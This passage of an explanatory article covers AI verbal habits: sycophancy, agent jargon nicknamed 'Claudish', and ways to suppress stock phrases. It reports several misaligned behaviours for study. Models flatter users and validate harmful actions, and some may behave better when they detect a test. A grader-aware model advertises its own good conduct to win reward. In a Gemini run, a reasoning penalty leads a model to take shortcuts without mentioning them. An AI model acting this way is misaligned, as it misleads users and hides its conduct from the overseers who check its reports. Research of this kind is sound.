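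The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Apart from one drop in the smallest model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so training had not broadly damaged their abilities. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.4 points to 7.0. When the researchers instead trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

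One remaining worry is that GPT-4o softened some corrections while making the answers warmer, so the models could have learned bad judgement directly from those examples. The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. If 2% of all the rewrites were faulty, a sample of that size would include no faulty ones 36% of the time.

However, another experiment suggests that faulty rewrites are not the whole cause. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to give three original models the same instructions to be warm, without further training. Their accuracy often fell too, but by less and not as consistently. Comparing the persona vectors for warmth and sycophancy might show whether the two traits overlap inside a model.

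These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not reproduce OpenAI's update. But they show that training a model to be friendlier can also change its judgement, even when the training includes no instruction to agree with anyone.

### Why users' ratings missed the problem

Cheng and colleagues studied how often chatbots validate people's actions and how people respond. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on three sets of messages:

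- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided that they were
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents.

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. The models affirmed the user in 51% of those posts, and on general advice they were 48 points above the human rate of 39%. On the harmful statements, they affirmed the action 47% of the time.

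The rates leave out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For general advice, 885 of the median model's answers counted, or 29%. So the study shows that models usually affirmed the action when they gave a clear verdict, but not that they affirmed it in most of their answers.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either validated or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those whose chatbot validated them ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

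Participants nevertheless rated the validating answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Some described the validating models as "objective" or "fair". The validating answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had little sign that the advice was one-sided. A thumbs-up given right after such an answer cannot reflect later effects, such as the user never apologizing.

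A rough calculation suggests that this preference could have a large effect in training. In the third experiment, the validating chatbot was rated 0.46 points higher for quality, and the published interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the validating chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. With β at 0.1, training against a reward model that learned a preference of that size would multiply the odds of a validating answer by nearly 40.

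That estimate compares validation with criticism, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often read neutral answers as approval. Most real answers fall between validation and criticism, so the preference for slightly more validation is probably weaker than the estimate.

In one of the experiments, 804 people read replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like in style, and either validating or critical. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, while validation had a large effect on both. So removing the friendly phrases from a validating answer would probably do little to protect the reader.

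### What an audit score measures

Developers now test for sycophancy more directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes it in an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes the model under test and another acts as a judge. According to a press report on an earlier model, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), scores run from 1 to 10, lower is better, and each score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is.

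Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any model so far on the audit. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) says that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes its results on other tests, which covered user wellbeing, policy violations and bias, as broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 5.

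An average score combines frequency and severity, so it doesn't show whether a model flatters mildly and often or severely and rarely. A model that averages 1.5 over 2,000 conversations might have scored 2 in half of them and 1 in the rest. It might also have scored 10 in 111 conversations and 1 in all the others, which would make it far more dangerous to someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

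The judge may also miss some problems. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic assessment, reports that the company audited Claude Mythos Preview with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The trends were similar with both, so Mythos Preview did not seem to favour itself. But both are Claude models, so they could tolerate the same kinds of validation.

Human testers can still notice things that the scores don't show, as they did with GPT-4o. Anthropic's testers found that Opus 4.7 tended to give in when users pushed back, although its sycophancy score was very similar to those of earlier models.

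A model can also improve its sycophancy score by becoming too harsh. In its safety document for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Sonnet 5 also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and its internal activations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour. If a future model flattered people less whenever it recognized a test, the test would underestimate its sycophancy in real use.

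## The compressed jargon of Claude and other agent models

In July 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked a programmer whether to delete some code. The programmer typed "Yes please", and the agent replied "You're absolutely right!" *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) begins a history of complaints about the agent's language with this exchange. By early 2026 users were complaining about other words, and later that year many found the agent's reports so compressed and full of jargon that they could hardly follow them. They nicknamed the style "Claudish".

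### What Claudish looks like

Much of the vocabulary comes from technical fields. A load-bearing wall holds up the house, and Claude uses "load-bearing" for functions and paragraphs that matter. A release that is "gated on" a review has to wait for it. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, points out in the university's *Q and A with the Experts* that none of these terms is new. Claude stands out for how often it uses them and how tightly it packs them together. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) adds hyphenated compounds that end in "-shaped" or "-gated" to the list.

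*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) gives further examples from text written by Claude and other models.

| Model's wording | Plain translation |
|---|---|
| "calendar it" | Put it in your calendar. |
| "this asymmetry bites" | This asymmetry causes a problem. |
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I checked that every test of the program's behaviour fails on the original code. |

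The first example turns a noun into a verb, and the second treats an abstract thing as if it could act. "Red" is programmers' slang for a failing test. A reader can work out any one of these phrases, but a page of them is tiring. *Write for people* (2026), from the newsletter Normcore Tech, complains that the titles and descriptions of proposed code changes have become unreadable, although the code has not.

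While the agent works, Claude Code shows a random word such as "Flibbertigibbeting" from a list of about 185. According to Jadhav, a person wrote the list and users can replace it, so these words are not one of the model's verbal tics.

Jadhav reports one user's count of "load-bearing", which rose from 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 to 12.0 in Opus 4.7, a 24-fold increase. The multiple is imprecise because, at the lower rate, a 40,000-word sample would contain the word only twice, and one use more or fewer would change the result greatly. Jadhav calls the count thin evidence but thinks the complaints are consistent enough to put the rise beyond doubt. Users were still reporting the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, even after adding rules against it to the instruction file that Claude Code reads.

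### What Anthropic has acknowledged

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. In its safety document for them, Anthropic describes the model's reasoning text (what it writes while working on a problem, before it answers) as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Most of the users' complaints, however, were about the model's answers and reports.

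Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after a long run with many tool calls, the model may write chains of arrows, refer to reasoning that the user never saw, or use overly technical phrasing. The guide suggests a system prompt that tells the model to write its final summary in complete sentences and to drop "hyphen-stacked compounds, or labels you made up earlier", but allows terse shorthand between tool calls.

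This suggests that the style starts in working notes and carries over into the final report. But long runs also involve more complicated work, which is harder to explain in any style.

### Comparing the prose with people's

Clark and colleagues tested whether models overuse constructions that earlier research links to difficult reading. They had models chat about everyday topics, look for bugs in real programs, and write school essays. In the first two settings another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user. The researchers then measured seven features:

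- clauses that leave out "that", as in "the job you hate"
- nouns used as verbs
- things as the subjects of verbs that normally need a person or an animal
- stacks of three or more nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- long distances between words that depend on each other, such as a verb and its subject
- pairs of words that never occur together in a large reference collection
- sequences of words that are improbable given that collection.

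Long sentences leave room for long distances, so the fifth measure needs an adjustment. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by length and calculated

$$D=\sum_{b} w_b\,\bar d_b$$

where $\bar d_b$ is a writer's average distance in group $b$, and the weight $w_b$ is that group's share of all such word links in Wikipedia. The result is the average distance each writer would have with Wikipedia's mix of sentence lengths.

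The human baselines were film subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. All nine larger models more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally describe living things than people did, and they used more rare word combinations. In chat, most of them also had longer distances between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns, and more clauses without "that". The nine included Claude, GPT-5.6 models and two Chinese open models, so the style's nickname is too narrow.

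The two results that hold for all nine models come only from the essays. In the other settings, the researchers did not score the human text for its use of things as the subjects of sentences, and they had already used that text as the reference for word combinations. The results therefore compare the models with school students and do not cover the coding reports that prompted the complaints.

As a second baseline for all three settings, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it where another wording was available. Rare word combinations, nouns used as verbs and things used as subjects all became rarer for almost all of the nine models. The changes were larger in chat and coding than in the essays, which the models wrote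 in a single reply. This fits Anthropic's warning about long sessions.

Translation software shifts any text towards common wording, so some of this drop would happen with anyone's prose. But text from the small Llama 3.1 models changed little, so the software can't account for the whole drop in the newer models.

The study also compares three versions of Olmo 3 7B. The effect was weakest in the base model, stronger in the Instruct version, and strongest in the Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Later training therefore seems more important than web text. That training could have strengthened the effect through reward or imitation, since Olmo 3 also learned from other models' answers.

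None of this measures how well people understood the text. Readers who work with these agents every day may find the constructions easier to understand than the earlier research would predict. Deng has caught himself calling things "byte-identical".

### Clearer prose in Opus 5.5

Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was partly a response to such complaints. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the model communicates better and that Anthropic described communication as a concern for users of Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also promises clearer writing than in the previous generation.

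Outside measurements support this. Clark and colleagues compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on the seven features in all three settings, and Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same ten chats, five coding sessions and 70 essays per model. If they were, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 9,000 tries. But the 95% intervals did not overlap in eight of the comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

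Druck also extended the earlier study of articles to Opus 5.5, which scored 37% lower than Opus 5 for mannered prose, meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. Its score was still about 1.6 times the human score, which implies that Opus 5's was about 2.5 times. Opus 5 assigned these scores, and it may be a poor judge of its own habits.

The number of words and phrases that the model used at least twice as often as people fell by only 4%, because new habits replaced many of the old ones. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. The improvement is also weak evidence of where Claudish came from, since the two models differ in many ways.

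### Work that nobody reads

Nobody has established why agents write this way. Clark and colleagues suspect the shift towards RL on mathematics and programming, where the reward depends on a correct result. A person rating answers might have marked down an obscure one, but automated tests don't measure how clearly the model describes its work.

That can explain why training did not remove the jargon, but not why the jargon spread. As the formula for a small bonus showed, when a reward does not depend on wording, training with a KL penalty does not change the relative probabilities of two equally successful wordings, so something else must make the compressed one more likely. A developer could test the idea by saving copies of a model throughout such a run, counting the seven features in each copy's writing, and then repeating the run with an added reward for reports that people understand.

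### Saving tokens

A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and developers sometimes penalize long outputs to save money. Either could favour compressed wording. To test the effect of a penalty, Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The reward for an answer $y$ was

$$R(y)=c(y)\,f(y)-\lambda\,|y|$$

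where $c$ is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 otherwise, $f$ does the same for the required format, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. Many of the sentences had two correct versions, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", which is one token longer.

If the short version saves Δ tokens, the best policy multiplies its odds by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$, which is the earlier formula with λΔ as the bonus. Half of the researchers' runs used a β of 0.04. At that setting, a penalty λ of 0.01 per token multiplies the odds of leaving out "that" by 1.3, and a penalty of 0.1 multiplies them by 12.

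In the experiment, the short versions became more common as the length penalty rose. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98% of the time. People vary their use of the word, and tend to include it when what follows is hard to predict. The habit also spread to phrases not in the training data, such as "sure the door was locked". Of four less similar constructions, only one shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

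In the runs with neither penalty, the preference for the short version ended up anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random seed. A model can therefore settle firmly on a wording that no reward favoured, and a tic may not be traceable to any reward.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but the model did not start using "load-bearing" or describing asymmetries that "bite". Saving tokens is a poor explanation for "load-bearing", which is longer than "essential", though it explains "calendar it" well. A stronger test would train an agent on real programming tasks with length penalties of several sizes and count the jargon in its reports.

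### Explanations from users

Users have guessed at other explanations. One is that developers train new models on records of earlier agents' sessions, and the new models learn to imitate the clipped notes in them. This would be the same loop that OpenAI described for goblins. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) says that models trained partly on Claude's output, such as Kimi K3, share its voice, but gives no counts. Anthropic could test this explanation by measuring how common the jargon is in the sessions it trains on, rewriting those sessions in plain English and training again.

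Some users suspect that the jargon helps the model think. "Gated on" expresses a dependency in two words, and a model tracking hundreds of dependencies may benefit from short ways to express them. To test this, a researcher could stop an agent halfway through a task, translate its notes into plain English and let it continue. If it then failed more often than an agent whose notes had been reworded in the same style, that would suggest the jargon is useful. Even so, the model would not need it in the final report.

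cmart also considers whether raters simply liked such sentences, and doubts it, because centuries of competition for readers never produced prose like Claude's. The objection is weak, because training can magnify a slight preference into a habit that the same raters would dislike, as with long answers. Counterfactual pairs of reports that differ only in the jargon would test the idea directly.

### Three habits linked to a grader

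Anthropic has evidence linking some other habits in Claude's coding reports to reward. In some training tasks, an AI model grades Claude's behavior as well as whether the code works. While studying a different version of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model often represented internally that a grader would score its work, usually without mentioning it.

The researchers then weakened that representation by steering the model away from the idea of a grader. To get the steering vector, they took the model's activations at the end of the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and subtracted its activations at the end of a similar prompt, which added that the assistant was in training and exploiting an AI judge. They repeated this with two other versions of the second prompt.

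With steering, the model less often labelled minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The grader's scores also fell, although the model's approach to the code changed little. This is good evidence that these habits helped the model earn reward and depended partly on its expecting a grader.

The three habits did not depend entirely on the model's internal signs of a grader. They also became rarer when Anthropic rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, although those signs weakened only modestly. None of the three habits is jargon, but the same method could test whether steering also makes "load-bearing" rarer.

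### Mixed languages and odd words in reasoning

The best controlled evidence about reward and strange reasoning text comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It first trained a model called R1-Zero with RL that rewarded only correct answers and a set format. The model learned to solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and often mixed Chinese and English. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

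$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

Guo and colleagues tested this reward on a smaller model in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The model's reasoning stayed in a consistent language with the reward, but increasingly mixed languages when trained without it. With the reward, results were about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in programming.

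Because the two runs differed in the reward, the test shows that rewarding consistent language prevents the mixing, but not that the mixing had earned reward. Switching languages may have helped the model solve some programming problems, which would explain the small drop in performance. Alternatively, the model's choice of language may have drifted because nothing in the reward kept it consistent, as with the use of "that" in the runs without penalties, and performance may have dropped because the model was given a second goal.

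OpenAI's reasoning model o3 developed a stranger vocabulary. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that o3's reasoning used words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow" and "marinade" in ways that their ordinary meanings don't explain. "Watchers" seemed to refer to whoever might be observing the model. RL is the most likely source, since it shaped o3's reasoning and little human writing resembles these passages. But the researchers did not retrain o3 with a different reward to test this, so the evidence is weaker than it is for DeepSeek.

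### When a penalty changes only the words

A developer who dislikes what appears in a model's reasoning could penalize it, as DeepSeek in effect did for mixed languages. Google did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

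A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training reinforces both. According to the formula for a small bonus, a penalty of size δ multiplies by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ the odds that a shortcut goes unmentioned. If Google's percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, a δ/β of about 1.5 would account for the change. The model does not need a plan to deceive, because answers that take the shortcut without mentioning it lose fewer points than answers that discuss it.

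Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning text would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Removing a phrase therefore doesn't necessarily change the behavior behind it. This hardly matters for "load-bearing", because people object only to the word itself. It matters more for a phrase like "judgement call", which can be an empty habit but can also tell a user that the model made a choice on its own. A model penalized for the phrase might keep making the same choices but stop telling users about them.

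Translating the text afterwards avoids this risk, because the model that wrote it earns no reward or penalty for its wording. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to translate between Claudish and plain English, using examples written by larger models. Their website completed 100,747 translations in both directions between 22 August and 2 September 2026. They have left systematic user studies for later, so it is unclear how faithful the translations are. A fluent translation could also make a confused passage look clear and mislead someone checking the model's reasoning for mistakes.

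## "Not X but Y" and other stock phrases

A model's verbal habits survive translation, so to remove one, a developer has to change what the model writes. Many readers now see it as a sign of AI when a text denies one description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Researchers have compared several ways to stop models from writing this pattern.

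*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) links the "not X but Y" pattern to epanorthosis, a figure of classical rhetoric in which speakers correct themselves for effect. Cicero used it against the conspirator Catiline, saying that the man was still alive, then correcting himself to say that he was even coming into the Senate.

### Why the pattern is hard to count

A program can find every "delve" in a text by searching for a few spellings, but "not X but Y" is harder to detect because it takes many forms and may stretch over two sentences. It also has ordinary uses. "The meeting is not on Tuesday but on Thursday" corrects a mistake if the reader expects the meeting on Tuesday. The sentence about the course corrects nothing, because the product is a course and denying it only makes it sound grander. Whether a denial is empty depends on what the reader already believed, which can't be determined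 from the words alone.

People also find it hard to tell real corrections from plain contrast. Boggia and a second annotator separately labelled possible corrections in 206 Italian passages of about 150 words each. They agreed 66% of the time, and judging by their published agreement score, chance alone would have produced about 48%. After settling their disagreements, they tested a program that searches for the "not … but" frame, and it found 52% of the real corrections. In text written by models, 82% of its hits were real corrections, compared with 17% in text written by people, who mostly use the same words for plain contrast.

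### Which genres overuse it

Boggia then used an English version of the program to count three forms ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y") in texts by people and by three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The prompts named a genre but did not mention rhetoric. The table gives rates per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
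| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Only the differences for oratory (p = 0.03) and informal answers (p = 0.05) reached significance, and neither would remain significant after correcting for seven tests. The human speeches were by Lincoln, Jefferson and similar figures, so changes in public speaking since then may explain part of the gap in oratory. The two larger models produced all of the excess in oratory, while Haiku matched the human rate.

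The program's errors matter more. If the English version makes the same errors as the Italian one, only about 17% of its hits in human text are real, compared with about 80% in model text. Correcting for this would multiply every ratio in the table by nearly five. Models would then use the figure about 11 times as often as people in oratory and six times as often in essays, and most of the apparent underuse in informal answers would disappear. The correction is crude, because the 17% comes from only about 30 hits and Boggia did not validate the English version, but it suggests that the table understates the overuse.

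Studies differ on how common the pattern is. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks and compared the results with human text written before ChatGPT. In email, workplace chat and social media posts, the median model used "not X but Y" no more often than people did. In essays, it used the pattern more than people did, but less than three times as much.

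*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that some models used "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as humans in creative writing. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compared 1,400 AI-written chapters with 258 prize-nominated novels and found that "not" was the word most distinctive of the AI chapters, though it did not separate this construction from ordinary negation. Both results contrast with Boggia's low figure for fiction, which came from different models and used Conan Doyle as the baseline. The pattern's reputation seems to come from persuasive and literary writing, and a model that overuses it there may rarely use it in a short email.

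### Em dashes

Em dashes are much easier to count, and the gap between models and people is far larger. Roongta and colleagues found at most 0.041 em dashes per 1,000 words in their human texts. The models' rates ranged from 0.5 to 26.7, depending on the model and the type of writing, so even the lowest was 12 times the highest human rate.

The comparison exaggerates the habit because the human texts were office emails, tweets, blog posts and chat messages, whose writers rarely typed em dashes. Edited books and magazines contain many more, so the models' rates might look less unusual beside them.

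In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if users tell ChatGPT in their custom instructions to avoid em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. The announcement covered only users who gave that instruction. The following year, Roongta and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and all 18 still used far more em dashes than the human texts did.

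### Reducing the pattern in Italian

Boggia tested several ways to reduce "not X but Y" in Italian speeches, advertising and essays. The instruction test used the three Claude models, and the training tests used Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives hits per 10,000 words. The tests used different prompts and sample sizes, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
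| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, advertising | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Training on preference pairs (DPO) | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning on plain rewrites | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Choosing the best of six answers | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished answer | 59.9 | 0.0 |

The instruction told the model to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern. Boggia observes that it brought the models to roughly the human rate, about 14 uses per 10,000 words in Italian speeches and 12 in essays. But that is an average. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the pattern altogether, while Haiku only halved its use. If the three wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches, so no single model was near the human rate.

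DPO taught the model to prefer the plain version in most of its 570 training pairs, but did not change what the model wrote by itself. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the plain versions in a larger set of 797 pairs nearly eliminated the figure of speech.

Because that second model used LoRA, Boggia could apply the trained changes at partial strength. At three-quarters strength, hits in essays fell from 51.3 to 12.3, close to the human figure, but at one-quarter strength, hits in advertising rose from 68.5 to 96.0. Each figure comes from 12 texts, so some of the unevenness may be noise.

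All these results depend on the same kind of program, which counts the phrases it is set to look for. The best of six answers was defined as the one with the fewest hits, so a lower count was almost guaranteed. A model could also lower its count by switching to "A course? No. A journey", which is just as empty but which the program does not look for. Boggia informally inspected the fine-tuned model's answers and found them coherent, but did not measure whether their meaning had changed.

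### Finding a model's stock phrases

Antislop, the system that Paech and colleagues built, handles thousands of phrases at once. It begins by finding them:

1. The model writes 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit.
2. A program counts every word, and every two- and three-word phrase after removing common words such as "the".
3. It divides each frequency by the frequency in human text, which comes from a word-frequency database, Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books.
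4. The items with the highest ratios go on a list of banned phrases.

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, used the character name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as it appears in human text. The ratio is so large mainly because people almost never use the name. Phrases better show what readers notice. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

Models from different developers share many of these habits. Paech and colleagues listed the 120 most overused words for each of 67 models, and "flickered" appeared on 98.5% of the lists. But the lists differed between model families, so each model needs its own list.

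### Backtracking during generation

The simplest way to block a word is to forbid its first token, but this blocks other words too. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", forbidding "cat" removes every word that begins with that token. Banning 8,000 phrases this way reduced a writing score from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Antislop's sampler, the part that picks each next token, waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then deletes the phrase, returns to the position where it began and lowers the probability of the token that started it:

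$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\cdot10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete ban). The sampler then draws a new token from those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

Partial bans still allow banned words that the answer needs. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With the ban strength $s$ at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is only about 5% as likely as that, below the 10% threshold, so the sampler keeps "Tapestry" and stops checking that position. In tests with $s$ at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

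A developer can also ban a sentence pattern with rules that describe its form. Paech and colleagues used a handful of such rules to cut "not X, but Y" to zero in Qwen3-4B. These rules don't distinguish justified contrasts from empty ones. Even a partial ban depends only on how likely the alternatives are, so the model could lose a useful correction whenever another wording was plausible.

With a complete ban, the sampler removed every listed phrase, and the writing score rose slightly. The main drawback is slower generation, because the model keeps discarding text and starting again. It produced 69% less text per second with 1,000 banned phrases and 96% less with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, since few applications need such long lists.

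### Fine-tuning on one token

To avoid this drawback, Paech and colleagues trained the model itself to avoid the banned phrases. Each time the sampler backtracks, it produces a training example. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara", the example marks the first token of that name as rejected and other likely continuations, such as "Nadia" or "Freya", as chosen. Training changes the model's preference at that one position.

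Let $y_r$ be the model's raw score for the rejected token and $y_c$ its score for a chosen one, before it converts scores into probabilities. With $\Delta_c=y_c-y_r$ and a target margin $m$, the main part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\log\bigl(1+e^{m-\Delta_c}\bigr)}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad w_c=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

The loss falls as the chosen tokens overtake the rejected one. Once a chosen token leads by $m$, its weight $w_c$ is zero and the loss stops pushing it higher. Two more terms penalize changes from the original model's raw scores, loosely for the chosen and rejected tokens and strictly for all others. Persona-preserving regularization works similarly, but it protects a model's default answers rather than the rest of the vocabulary.

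When the researchers effectively disabled the cutoff at $m$, the writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6, and the model repeated single words.

The method is called final token preference optimization (FTPO). The table compares it with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using the same training pairs. GPT-5 judged writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Version | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | General knowledge | Variety of words |
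|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 phrases | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 56.5% | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 74 |

FTPO removed more phrases than DPO and did much less damage. The paper's abstract describes performance as maintained or improved, which slightly overstates the results. The version with 2,000 banned phrases lost three points on general knowledge and nearly four on long stories, though scores on school mathematics stayed within about a point of the original. FTPO removed 89% of the banned phrases from a Mistral model but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers trained just the output layer because the model was more easily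 damaged.

The paper reports no FTPO result for "not X, but Y". That would be a harder test because the pattern often begins with the token "not", and a model that learned to avoid that token might also lose ordinary negations.

### What the Slop Score rewards

Samuel Paech also created the EQ-Bench Slop Score, which many developers could use as a target because a program calculates it automatically. According to *Output-Space Search* (2026), it combines three counts:

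$$S=0.60\,W+0.25\,C+0.15\,T$$

Here $W$ measures overused words from a fixed list, $C$ measures "not X, but Y" constructions, and $T$ measures overused three-word phrases. Lower scores are better.

With these weights, a change of vocabulary improves the total most. Suppose all three parts use the same scale and a model scores 60 for words, 20 for constructions and 40 for phrases, for a total of 47. If a developer then reduces the word score to 20 but the construction score quadruples to 80, the total falls to 38, an apparent improvement. A new favourite word that isn't on the list would not count at all.

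The Slop Score partly tracks generic machine prose. *Output-Space Search* measured how closely stories resembled Qwen3's default style and found a correlation of 0.56 with the score, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

Any such weights are partly a matter of taste. Roongta and colleagues, who work for a company that sells an AI email program, built a different score from length, repeated openings, paragraph rhythm and stock phrases. When they tried 500 random sets of weights, none ranked all 18 of their models in the same order as the original score. Human judgment isn't a firm standard either. Roongta and colleagues note that *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) found weak agreement between pairs of readers on which texts were slop, and some pairs agreed less often than chance would predict.

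### Four places to intervene

A developer can try to remove a stock phrase by instructing the model, applying a rule during generation, fine-tuning, or changing the reward. The evidence for each method comes from different models and phrases, so any comparison between them is rough.

| Place | Cost | Side effects | Substitute phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Almost none | May remove justified uses; some models comply only partly | Boggia did not measure them |
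| Rule during generation | Slower output, especially with long lists | Little measured loss of quality | Likely, unless the rule covers them |
| Fine-tuning | One training run | Small losses with FTPO, large ones with DPO | Several alternatives share the gain |
| Reward | New reward data and another RL run | Can overcorrect or hide a behaviour | Any wording that the reward still favours |

The obvious first step is to tell the model to avoid a phrase, which a user can do without access to the model's weights. Like the Codex line about goblins, such an instruction leaves the habit in the model. Paech and colleagues warn that a long list of words to avoid may prompt a model to use them, although Boggia's single instruction did not have that effect.

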